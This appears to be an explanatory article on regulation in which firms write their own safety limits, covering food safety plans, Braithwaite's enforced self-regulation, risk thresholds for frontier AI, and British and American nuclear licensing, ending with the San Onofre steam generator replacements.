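# Self-defined safety thresholds in regulation

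## How a firm comes to write its own safety limit

On most roads the state sets one speed limit for everyone. If the limit is 30, a driver who does 40 breaks the law. Suppose drivers proposed their own limits. A courier writes to the road authority that in her van, with her brakes and her experience, 45 is safe on this road in dry weather. An official accepts the figure, which becomes her legal limit, and the police can fine her for doing 46. She can now endanger people either by driving faster than 45 or by asking for 45 when the safe figure was 35, but a speed camera can detect only the speeding.

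Regulators of nuclear power, medicines, banking and aviation have long let firms write some of their own safety limits, and lawmakers have begun to do the same with artificial intelligence. A *self-defined threshold* is a safety limit, requirement or permitted scale of activity whose content the regulated firm writes. It can be a requirement, such as a duty to test a pump every month. It can be an *activity level*, meaning how much of a hazardous activity the firm carries on, such as the power at which it runs a reactor or the quantity of radioactive material it holds. Or it can be a trigger for action, a value at which the firm must stop, repair something or add a safeguard. Often the firm's threshold must stay inside an *outer limit*, which the regulator or the law sets. For example, the courier might be free to propose any speed up to 50.

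### Rules about equipment, results and plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular filter. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as a limit on how much of a chemical workers inhale, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. *Management-based regulation* applies earlier, at the planning stage. It requires firms to plan for a risk and manage it, but lets them decide what the plan contains.

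In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each processor goes through its production line stage by stage and lists what could contaminate the food. It identifies the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard, sets a critical limit for each point, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. The department publishes guides with examples, but the processor chooses the limits. The processor can start using its plan without government approval, although inspectors may later find the plan inadequate.

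A firm does not always have to follow the plan it writes. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires large users of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan for using less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to carry it out.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation is most justified when officials can't readily prescribe either a result or a technology. Officials can prescribe a result if they can measure the harm cheaply. They can prescribe equipment if the firms are much alike and their technology is stable, because they can then find out what works. Inspectors can't see bacteria on meat, and the meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results come back. Chemical accidents are rare, so a plant with no accidents may be safe or merely lucky. The US workplace-safety rule on these accidents also covered more than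 25,000 facilities, from oil companies to public wastewater works. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the conditions that stop a government from writing the rule also make it hard for the government to tell whether a firm has written a good one.

### The firm writes, the state ratifies

A more demanding version of the idea is two decades older. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite was looking for ways to control corporate crime. He thought companies could police themselves better than governments could police them, but were no more willing to do it. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) therefore proposed that the law compel them to. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) revised the scheme and placed it midway between voluntary self-regulation and direct command by the state.

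Under *enforced self-regulation*, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, and citizens' groups may comment while it decides. The company then enforces its rules through an internal compliance group. If managers overrule that group, its director must report them to the agency or face criminal liability. Government inspectors mostly check that the group is independent and tough. Breaking the company's own rules is an offence in law, as if a legislature had written them.

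The legislature first sets minimum standards that limit which rules the agency may ratify. For American coal mines, Braithwaite suggested that the legislature could forbid the agency to accept a company's rules unless they promised more safety than the existing statute, or could direct it to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a given year. Ayres and Braithwaite add that an agency could publish a default rule and let a firm replace it with its own. If the default is stricter than most firms would like, a firm that wants a change has to propose and justify it.

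Braithwaite's main illustration is company accounts. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair", which is so loose that a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to approve what it had done. A detailed rule for everyone would have to suit banks, manufacturers and corner shops. A company that wrote its own accounting rules could make them precise, and these are supposed to be easier to enforce than the public rule because a prosecutor would have something definite to prove.

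Enforced self-regulation requires *prior approval*, which means a regulator must accept a firm's threshold, or a change to it, before it takes effect. This is stricter than the American system for meat, where a firm's critical limits take effect without anyone's agreement.

### What delegation gains

The simplest argument for letting firms write their own limits is that they know their own plants. Braithwaite visited the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent three inspectors there twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1989 estimate that American regulators monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year.

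Any single rule also fits some firms poorly. Braithwaite describes Australian slaughterhouses caught between health officials, who wanted the floors washed often, and safety officials, who wanted them dry because the workers carried knives. He would have let each slaughterhouse propose its own solution in consultation with its workers. He also borrows an argument from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser: as a uniform standard tightens, compliance costs more while the expected fine stays about the same, so more firms risk the fine. Past some point, a stricter standard produces worse results overall. That point differs between an old factory and a new one, which is a reason to give them different limits.

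Technology also changes faster than government rules. A drug maker that invents a better quality test could change its own rule at once, but an agency changing a general rule must worry that every other company will demand the same exemption without having the better test. People may also take more care over rules they wrote themselves. One drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out.

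### What delegation risks

But a firm that writes its own limit has a conflict of interest, because it pays for a strict limit while the public gets most of the benefit. Braithwaite concedes that company lawyers would go over the rules more carefully than any official, that many companies would slip provisions past the agency, and that there is "no satisfactory answer" to the objection. His partial reply is that prosecutions usually fail because of complexity, so short rules for one company should be harder to evade than long rules for all of them. He leaves that as a question for research. He would not let firms set every limit themselves. He argues that the limit on coal dust in mine air should be a single national figure, and that a mine that cannot meet it should close.

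The other danger is that the regulator cannot judge what the firm has written. Coglianese and Lazer cite early evidence from the food programmes, drawn from reports by Congress's audit office. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants closely in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the firm's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. Most of these violations were flaws in the plans themselves, which an inspector checking only whether a plant followed its plan would have missed.

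Oversight of fish processors was worse. The Food and Drug Administration visited each processor once a year and looked at one product line, which was not running about half the time. Three years into the programme, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only a firm can find are also the easiest for it to leave out of its plan.

Prior approval is the obvious remedy, and it takes less staff time than one might expect. American mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most company plans for roofs, dust and ventilation in a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan might take thirty. But about nine in ten dust plans were just the agency's own questionnaire, filled in by the company, and they were quick to approve because the company had written so little itself. Innovative plans take longer because the regulator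 has the least to compare them with, and they are also the plans where the firm's knowledge is most valuable.

### What a fine does to the wording

An example with invented numbers shows why enforcement alone does not solve the problem. A firm gains 10 by running its plant above a strict limit, but doing so carries a 50 per cent chance of a fine of 30. The expected fine is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than the gain, so the firm stays below the limit.

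If the firm writes the limit itself, it chooses one above the level at which it wants to run. It gains its 10 by running at that level and never breaches the limit, so its expected fine is zero, even if the penalty for a breach is ten times larger. The firm has a perfect compliance record, but its plant is as dangerous as it would be if the firm were breaking the law.

Vague wording has the same effect but is harder to notice. Suppose the firm keeps the strict limit in spirit but promises only to stay at "appropriate" levels, and this cuts the chance of a successful fine from 50 to 20 per cent. The expected fine falls to 6, and running above the strict limit becomes profitable again.

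Even an honest firm that intends to obey its safety limit has a reason to set a loose one. Suppose it would accidentally cross a strict limit one year in ten, and the regulator would catch half of these breaches. With a fine of 30, the firm expects to pay 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 a year. With a fine of 300, it expects to pay 15, and any sensible manager would ask for a looser limit. A heavier fine therefore encourages firms to take more care to stay within their limits, but also to write looser ones.

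Refusing loose limits is not enough to stop a firm from proposing them. If the regulator spots half of them and only sends them back, the firm risks nothing and still gains 5 on average. If the regulator also fines the firm 30 for each loose limit it spots, the expected fine is back to 15 and it is no longer worth proposing one. But if the regulator can recognise only one loose limit in ten, the expected fine is 3, and the firm will still propose them. The regulator therefore has to penalise loose limits as well as breaches, and how well this works depends on how well it can judge limits.

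Coglianese and Lazer reach a related result about planning. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance that a planning exercise will reveal a saving of $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the exercise will reveal a safety measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the exercise loses the firm $100,000 on average. A firm that is free to choose will then not plan, and one that has already planned has a reason to hide what it found. They conclude that a duty to carry out plans must be accompanied, at a minimum, by some duty to plan openly.

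### What happened when states required plans

The best measurements of what firm-written plans achieve in practice come from pollution. In the early 1990s fourteen American states brought in laws requiring industrial plants to plan how they would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. The economist Lori Snyder Bennear compared plants under these laws with similar plants elsewhere. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that she found the plants under the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than the others.

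Massachusetts credited its law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, and of a still larger fall in emissions. But emissions fell faster than the national average in many New England states, including some with no such law, so comparing Massachusetts with the whole country could overstate the law's effect. Bennear's design deals with much of that problem, though states that pass planning laws may differ from their neighbours in other ways too.

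It is less clear how far her result applies to safety limits. Massachusetts officials described the purpose of planning as helping plants find reductions that made economic sense *for them*. About 80 per cent of the plants in one survey had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, though they had no duty to do so. Planning works there by making managers look for savings they had neglected. A reactor operator or a bank that writes its own limit is deciding how much profit to give up, so its interest conflicts with the public's.

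The food programme is a closer example, since processors must keep to their critical limits. After the new system came in, salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. However, these before-and-after figures have no comparison group, and some of the fall may be due to the department's own salmonella standards and testing.

Coglianese and Nash set Bennear's study beside three others, whose results are more mixed. A survey of 3,200 factories found that plants whose customers had made them adopt environmental management systems reported improvements in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements predated the programme. Researchers who studied the clean-up of the Charles River in Boston gave much of the credit to inspections and enforcement. Coglianese and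 Nash think such strategies should be used more, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the "mainstay" of environmental protection. That seems a fair reading, since only one of the four studies found a clear effect from a legal duty to plan.

### What the limit measures

A limit's usefulness also depends on the quantity it refers to. In artificial intelligence, limits can refer to any of three quantities, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) clearly explains how they differ.

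A *compute threshold* is an amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

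A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs further safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can probe for such an ability, but it is an imperfect guide to harm, which also depends on who can use the model and how well society has prepared. AI developers set out their thresholds for severe risk in *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that also state what they will do when a model reaches one.

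A *risk threshold* limits the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Older industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

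In principle, a risk threshold is preferable because the aim is to limit harm. But Koessler and colleagues judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend first settling how much risk is acceptable, then mapping how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then finding the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. People also disagree about who should set these thresholds.

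They also argue for fixing any threshold in advance, because a company with a finished model has every incentive to decide that its risks are acceptable, and a threshold already in writing makes that harder. They admit that a company that cannot shift the limit may understate the risk instead. An AI developer that sets a risk threshold and then estimates the risk has two chances to favour itself, while the firm in the invented example had only one.

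### Six questions about any self-defined threshold

Whether a firm is accountable for the safety limit it chooses, as well as for staying within that limit, depends on arrangements that vary considerably by industry. Asking six questions makes these arrangements clear.

1. **Who proposes the limit?** The firm may start from a blank page, or choose a figure inside a narrow outer limit.
2. **Who judges it first, and by what standard?** That may be a regulator with the power of prior approval, an outside auditor, or nobody until something goes wrong. Some regulators judge a number, others an argument, such as the safety case at a British nuclear site.
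3. **Does it bind in law?** A Massachusetts toxics plan does not. A company rule under Braithwaite's scheme would.
4. **Who may change it?** A *change rule* says which changes the firm may make alone and which need prior approval. It matters most to a *licensee*, a firm that may carry on a hazardous activity only under a licence from a regulator, because a limit that was strict on the day of the licence can loosen a little each year afterwards.
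5. **Who can see a breach?** A fish inspector who comes once a year depends on the firm's own records for the rest of it.
6. **What does a breach cost?** The price may be a fine, a lost licence, a forced shutdown or some bad publicity, and it may fall on the firm for writing a bad limit or only for crossing the one it wrote.

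## Operator-written rules at British nuclear sites

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in Great Britain must first get a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence. The conditions, printed in full in ONR's 24-page *Licence condition handbook* (2017), do not specify any temperature, pressure or permitted quantity of plutonium. More than half require the licensee, in these or nearly these words, to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for tasks such as training staff or maintaining the plant.

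Two further clauses usually follow. One requires the licensee to submit for approval any parts of its arrangements that ONR specifies, and the other bars it from changing an approved part without ONR's approval. ONR therefore chooses which of the company's own rules need prior approval, and the rest take effect without it.

The British government calls this approach "goal setting". The government's *How we regulate radiological and civil nuclear safety in the UK* (2021) argues that employers can adopt whatever suits their circumstances and will keep improving instead of stopping at a prescribed standard. ONR adds that if a regulator wrote detailed design rules, it would take over some of the operator's responsibility for safety.

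### One container in a glovebox

Workers handle plutonium inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its walls. If too much plutonium collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction and release a burst of radiation. The amount needed for this depends on how the plutonium is arranged and what surrounds it.

Licence Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an "adequate" *safety case* for any operation that may affect safety. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a specified activity is safe enough under specified conditions. (Some researchers now propose safety cases for AI.) The operator's safety case must identify the limits and conditions that safety requires, which the licence calls *operating rules*.

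The glovebox is an example from ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* for this condition, which ONR updated in August 2026. A rule listing every variable in the physics would be hard to follow at a workbench, so ONR prefers a limit of one container of a given type in the glovebox at any time, which operators can check by counting. ONR tells inspectors to look for rules that are based on things operators can readily measure, avoid words such as "approximately", and leave enough margin for instrument error that a limit can't be breached while the reading still appears safe.

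The company's own staff judge the rule first. ONR can require the company to refer it to its nuclear safety committee, which must have at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the company's operations. The company must send ONR the committee's minutes within 14 days and tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation has a similar safeguard.

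ONR can also require the company to submit the rule for approval, and does so when it thinks it needs more control. Inspectors trace a sample of the remaining rules back to the safety case and check whether the justification for each is good enough. An operating rule can therefore take effect before anyone outside the company has assessed it.

The rule is legally binding whether or not ONR has approved it, because Condition 23 requires the licensee to keep to its operating rules "at all times". Breaking a licence condition is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or a prison sentence. A company can therefore be prosecuted for letting a second container into the glovebox, even though no official set the one-container limit.

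Condition 23 also partly solves the problem of the firm that writes a loose limit and never breaches it. The safety case must be adequate, so a company breaks its licence if it relies on a poor case to justify a loose limit. The company also has a separate duty to reduce risk under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and ONR warns that following the operating rules may not be enough to meet it. But an inadequate safety case is much harder to prove than the presence of a second container, because an inspector has to dispute the physics and the probabilities with the engineers who know the plant best.

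### Changing the rule and breaking it

If ONR has approved the limit of one container, the operator can't raise it to two without ONR's approval, although ONR can agree to suspend the rule for a time. If ONR has not approved the limit, the operator can change it through its own procedures. ONR expects the operator to treat this like a change to the plant itself and to write a new justification, with more depth the more the change matters for safety. The operator initially decides how much it matters. ONR also tells inspectors to look out for "temporary" rules that have been in place for a long time, because an operator could use them to avoid the full procedure.

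The company is also usually the first to notice a breach. ONR suggests that operators might formally check temperatures and pressures every hour, and equipment availability at every shift change. It accepts that "at all times" may in practice mean one check per shift, so a second container could sit in the glovebox for hours before anyone noticed. Staff must record their checks, and other people must evaluate the records.

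The operator has to report breaches to ONR, but its own safety case identifies which operating rules matter for reporting. ONR's guide advises against setting the reporting threshold so low that routine variation produces many trivial reports. That is sensible for a temperature that fluctuates around its limit, but it leaves the operator to set the reporting threshold as well as the limit. If the operator sets the reporting threshold too high, ONR may learn of some breaches only when an inspector finds them in the records.

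Condition 15 requires the operator to review its safety cases periodically. The review covers at least the next ten years and compares the plant with modern standards, including those introduced after it was built. The operator must then make improvements unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A rule that was good enough in 1990 can therefore become inadequate without being loosened. An operator doesn't need ONR's specific permission to extend a plant's life, but it needs an up-to-date review and an adequate safety case. ONR can stop it from operating if either falls short.

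### As low as reasonably practicable

The 1974 Act requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear industry usually uses the phrase *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, and ONR treats the two phrases as equivalent. The courts have explained the duty as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The operator can decline a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

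According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), most decisions start with good practice, meaning published standards and what similar plants already do. If good practice is clear and the operator follows it fully, ONR generally won't ask for a comparison of costs and benefits. It asks for one when good practice is unclear or doesn't quite fit, or when an accident would be very serious.

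Here is such a comparison, with invented numbers. A second cooling pump would reduce the chance of an accident from 3 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The accident would kill 50 people, and the plant will run for another 40 years. The pump would therefore prevent 0.00002 × 50 × 40 = 0.04 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2.5 million, the benefit is £100,000.

Suppose the pump costs £600,000, six times what it is worth. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. But if a cost has to exceed ten times the benefit to be grossly disproportionate, the operator must buy the pump, and could refuse it only if it cost more than £1 million.

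The law does not fix the factor of ten. ONR says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the point and that it has no formula of its own. For high risks it starts from ten, a figure that comes from evidence to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a power station in Suffolk. It is also uncertain whether the disproportion must be gross. The lawyer Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called that test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute.

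The operator also supplies most of the other numbers. If it estimated that the accident would kill 20 people instead of 50, the benefit would fall to £40,000. Ten times that is £400,000, so the operator would no longer have to buy the £600,000 pump. ONR guards against this mainly by expecting cautious assumptions and a safety case built on several independent arguments, so that no single estimate decides the outcome. It also refuses to accept an operator's inability to afford a measure as a sufficient reason for leaving it out.

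### Numbers that are mostly not law

ONR has numerical outer limits, but most of them guide its inspectors and do not bind operators. Each has two levels. ONR regards a risk above the Basic Safety Level as unacceptable and one below the Basic Safety Objective as broadly acceptable. Most nuclear activities fall in between, where ONR concentrates on whether the operator has shown that the risk is ALARP.

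| Risk from accidents at the site | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | Target for assessors |
| Death of a given person on the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | Target for assessors |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | Target for assessors |

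The exceptions are the radiation dose limits in the Ionising Radiations Regulations, such as the maximum dose for workers. Employers have an absolute duty not to exceed these limits, whatever the cost.

A plant that exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 risk of death each year does not break any numerical legal limit. But ONR would take this as a strong sign that the operator had failed in its duty to reduce risk, and would consider shutting the plant down. It would let the plant continue only if the operator showed that no reasonably practicable measure could reduce the risk further in the short term, and had a clear plan to reduce it later.

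This flexibility matters most for old waste stores, which nobody can switch off. ONR considers the risks at a number of facilities from Britain's early nuclear programmes already unacceptable, or likely to become so if the operators do nothing. The risk grows as the buildings decay, but removing the waste temporarily increases it, so a rigid limit would forbid the clean-up.

An operator whose risks are below one in a million must still make any reasonably practicable improvement. ONR will check that the claimed figure is justified, but will generally not spend time pressing for further improvements.

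### What ONR does about a breach

ONR can respond to a shortfall with advice, a formal notice, a refusal of permission or, in the most serious cases, prosecution. The licence also lets it order a shutdown, after which the operator can't restart without ONR's consent. Many operators would probably fear a shutdown more than a fine, because an idle plant earns nothing.

ONR doesn't punish every shortfall. It may permit an activity even if the operator has not fully shown that the risks are ALARP, provided the gap is small enough that refusal would be disproportionate. The operator's record can make ONR's response tougher but never milder. ONR also considers whether the operator was deliberately avoiding its legal duties for commercial gain. A prosecution in England or Wales also needs a realistic prospect of conviction and must be in the public interest.

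Companies also write security plans, which ONR enforces. In 2024 it prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in Cumbria, for breaking the company's own approved security plan. ONR doesn't use its numerical risk levels for security, because an intelligent attacker's behaviour is hard to estimate this way. A specific, approved plan is therefore especially useful to a prosecutor, who can compare what the company did with what it had promised.

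### The charge of too much caution

In 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), made 47 recommendations. In it, Fingleton describes Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considers regulation central to its decline as a nuclear power. He argues that the system punishes failure but can't reward success, which makes people averse to risk. They protect themselves with elaborate procedures, and can excuse a poor outcome by showing that they followed them. He wants safety cases to become documents that operators use, instead of paperwork for the regulator's approval.

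The taskforce found that companies and regulators both err on the side of caution, whereas the usual worry about self-defined thresholds is that firms will make them too loose. One explanation it offers is that much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to cut costs or contest a regulator's excessive demands. A company in that position may find it easier to add a safeguard, or another hundred pages to its safety case, than to argue. A longer safety case doesn't guarantee a stricter limit, however, because it can still rest on one bad estimate, and its length makes the estimate harder to find.

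The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised shorter safety cases that operators would own and understand, and said consultancies should no longer write them to "tick boxes for regulators". It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to ask independent experts to clarify what counts as a tolerable risk in the nuclear sector.

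The government's main numerical complaint is about ONR's target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives members of the public, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government says the target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. ONR says such a target is only the level below which it stops pressing for improvements. But if that level is very low, operators have to justify even very small doses, so the complaint has some force even though the target is not a legal limit.

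ONR has put up little public resistance. When the taskforce reported, ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove "any unnecessary burden" while keeping rigorous standards. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes new guidance, issued in June 2026, as an attempt to make safety cases a practical tool for operators again. In July, ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) proposed replacing the regulator's numerical targets with "risk indicators" and renaming the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels", a more accurate description of what the lower figure does. ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026.

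In support of the existing system, ONR points out that there have been few severe accidents, so estimates of their likelihood are very uncertain, and that cautious assumptions and several lines of argument make a mistake less dangerous. But it accepts part of the criticism, saying that overly pessimistic assumptions about a severe accident can lead an operator to conclude wrongly that nothing more is worth doing, when a realistic estimate would have revealed a useful improvement.

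Lawyers have voiced more concern than the regulator. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers notes that safety cases will have to stay detailed and technical enough to satisfy ONR that the operator is controlling its risks. It expects that some risks that would stop a licence application today may become acceptable, and warns against losing appropriate caution where a mistake could be catastrophic.

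Neither side has decisive evidence. Fingleton himself says that the sector has an excellent safety record and expert, independent regulators, and he expects simpler processes to improve safety. But that record can't show how much of the caution was necessary, because severe accidents would also be rare under a somewhat laxer system. The taskforce did not directly reference the consultation responses and evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, which makes its account of waste hard to check.

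A new statutory objective for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) could affect operators' limits more than any other reform. It would let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security. ONR now decides first whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), looking only at matters within the operator's control, and considers wider factors when it chooses how to respond. If ONR considered growth only when choosing its response, it might tolerate more shortfalls but would still classify them as shortfalls. If it also considered growth when deciding whether a risk is ALARP, the country's demand for electricity could lead it to accept an operating rule that it would now judge inadequate.

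## Licensee-proposed limits in American nuclear regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials in the United States, approves a reactor's main operating limits before the reactor can run, whereas many British operating rules take effect before any official has looked at them. Once the NRC has approved the limits, the operator decides for itself whether a change to the plant is big enough to need the NRC's permission.

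### What a hospital promises

Hospitals, universities and factories also need a licence if they hold more than a small quantity of radioactive material. An applicant describes the material it wants and the precautions it will take. The NRC explains its expectations in a series of volumes that includes *Consolidated Guidance about Materials Licenses* (2000), and an applicant can promise more than the guidance recommends.

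In December 1982 the NRC told staff in one region not to cite licensees for breaking a promise stricter than the guidance, as long as they met the guidance. Another NRC office objected. By June 1983, according to the NRC's *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses*, the agency had settled on the opposite policy, under which inspectors should cite a licensee that breaks its licence conditions even if these go beyond the accepted minimum.

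The difference matters for *investigation levels*, which are doses above which a licensee promises to find out why a worker received so much radiation. Suppose the law allows a worker 50 millisieverts a year and the guidance suggests investigating any dose above 10. One hospital promises to investigate anything above 5, and a nurse there receives 8. Her dose is legal, but if the hospital fails to investigate it, inspectors would cite the hospital under the 1983 policy and not under the 1982 instructions.

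A second hospital that promised only what the guidance suggests could ignore the same dose. The 1983 policy therefore gives a cautious applicant a reason to promise less. Not enforcing such promises still looks worse, because an applicant could then win its licence with promises it never had to keep.

### Limits on a reactor

A company that wants to run a reactor submits a safety analysis report, with calculations of how the plant would respond to possible accidents. Under the federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR), the company also proposes *technical specifications*, the limits and requirements that follow from that analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can add its own specifications, and the final set becomes part of the licence.

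A *safety limit* caps a quantity such as pressure or temperature to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. It comes directly from the company's analysis. In an example from the NRC, the analysis assumes that the pressure of the reactor's cooling water never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the safety limit is 1,325.

The specifications include a *limiting safety system setting*, the value at which automatic equipment acts. The operator must choose a setting that lets the equipment correct the problem before the reactor crosses the safety limit. Suppose the pressure can climb another 120 pounds after the equipment triggers, and the gauge can read 25 pounds too low. With a safety limit of 1,325 pounds, the highest acceptable setting is then 1,325 − 120 − 25 = 1,180.

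A lower setting would be safer, but it would also cause more unnecessary shutdowns. The company itself calculated the rise of 120. If it calculated a rise of only 60, it could justify a setting of 1,240. The NRC therefore has to judge the calculation as well as the limit.

If the pressure passes 1,325, the operator must shut the reactor down, tell the NRC, and investigate the cause. The operator can't restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it. This is a severe penalty for a commercial plant, and it applies without the NRC having to prove in court that anyone was at fault.

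A *limiting condition for operation* is the minimum equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. The NRC generally wants all the duplicate parts of a safety system to work, so that the plant can survive the failure of any one of them. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool it alone, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. When one pump is out for repair, the chance of having no cooling rises a hundredfold, to one in 100. The specifications might still let the reactor run for up to three days while the pump is repaired, and require the operator to shut it down if the repair takes longer.

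An applicant can't leave out a limit just because it is inconvenient, since the regulation requires a limiting condition for certain items. These include equipment that the safety analysis relies on as a main defence against an accident, and equipment that experience or a risk assessment has shown to matter for public safety. Operators licensed before August 1995 do not have to update their licences to meet these criteria. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005) provides model texts for different types of reactor. An applicant that adopts them leaves the NRC less to judge, much as coal companies did when they filled in the mining agency's dust questionnaire.

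The operator does most of the checking for breaches. Its own staff carry out the tests, calibrations and inspections set out in the specifications, and it must report to the NRC in writing when certain limits are crossed.

### Changing the plant without asking

Some of the oldest American licences have no separate technical specifications, and the regulation treats the whole safety analysis report as binding instead. If every licence worked this way, an operator might need a formal amendment to replace a valve. Even licences with a shorter list of binding limits accumulate many amendments, and the NRC licence for the Omaha Public Power District's reactor reached amendment number 257.

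The *change rule* for American reactors, in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, saves operators from seeking an amendment every time. An operator can alter the plant or procedures in its safety report, or run a test that the report does not cover, without prior approval. It can't do so if this would alter the technical specifications, and it must also get an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

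- make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
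- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the calculation methods in the safety report.

The operator applies these criteria itself. It must write down why each change doesn't need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of each change with a summary of the evaluation. Unless an inspector checks sooner, the NRC may first hear of a change almost two years after the operator made it.

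The wording dates from a rule by the NRC (1999), which introduced the idea of a minimal increase. NRC guidance describes the previous version as effective but widely seen as too strict. Operators had sought amendments for many changes with little or no effect on the plant. They had also dropped some beneficial changes to avoid the process, so requiring an amendment for every change can make a plant less safe.

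But "minimal" is vague. For accident consequences, NRC staff accepted an increase of up to 10 per cent of the gap between the calculated figure and the regulatory guideline, unless a stricter guideline applied first. If the guideline for the dose after an accident is 100 units and the safety report calculates 40, the gap is 60, so the operator can make a change that adds up to 6 units to the dose without asking the NRC.

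Under the rule, the new figure of 46 then becomes the starting point. The next change can add a tenth of the remaining 54, bringing the figure to 51.4, and after ten changes it is about 79. The operator has then used almost two-thirds of its margin without prior approval, through steps that were each minimal. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, objected that the 10 per cent figure was not sufficiently justified, although the staff and the industry agreed on it.

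### The steam generators at San Onofre

San Onofre was a nuclear plant on the California coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in two reactors, starting one replacement in 2009 and the other in 2010. A steam generator is a large vessel full of thin tubes. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through the tubes and boils clean water around them, so a damaged tube can let radioactivity escape.

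The replacements differed in design from the originals. Edison evaluated them under the change rule, concluded that it did not need a licence amendment, and installed them without the NRC's prior approval. NRC inspectors examined the matter in 2009 and agreed.

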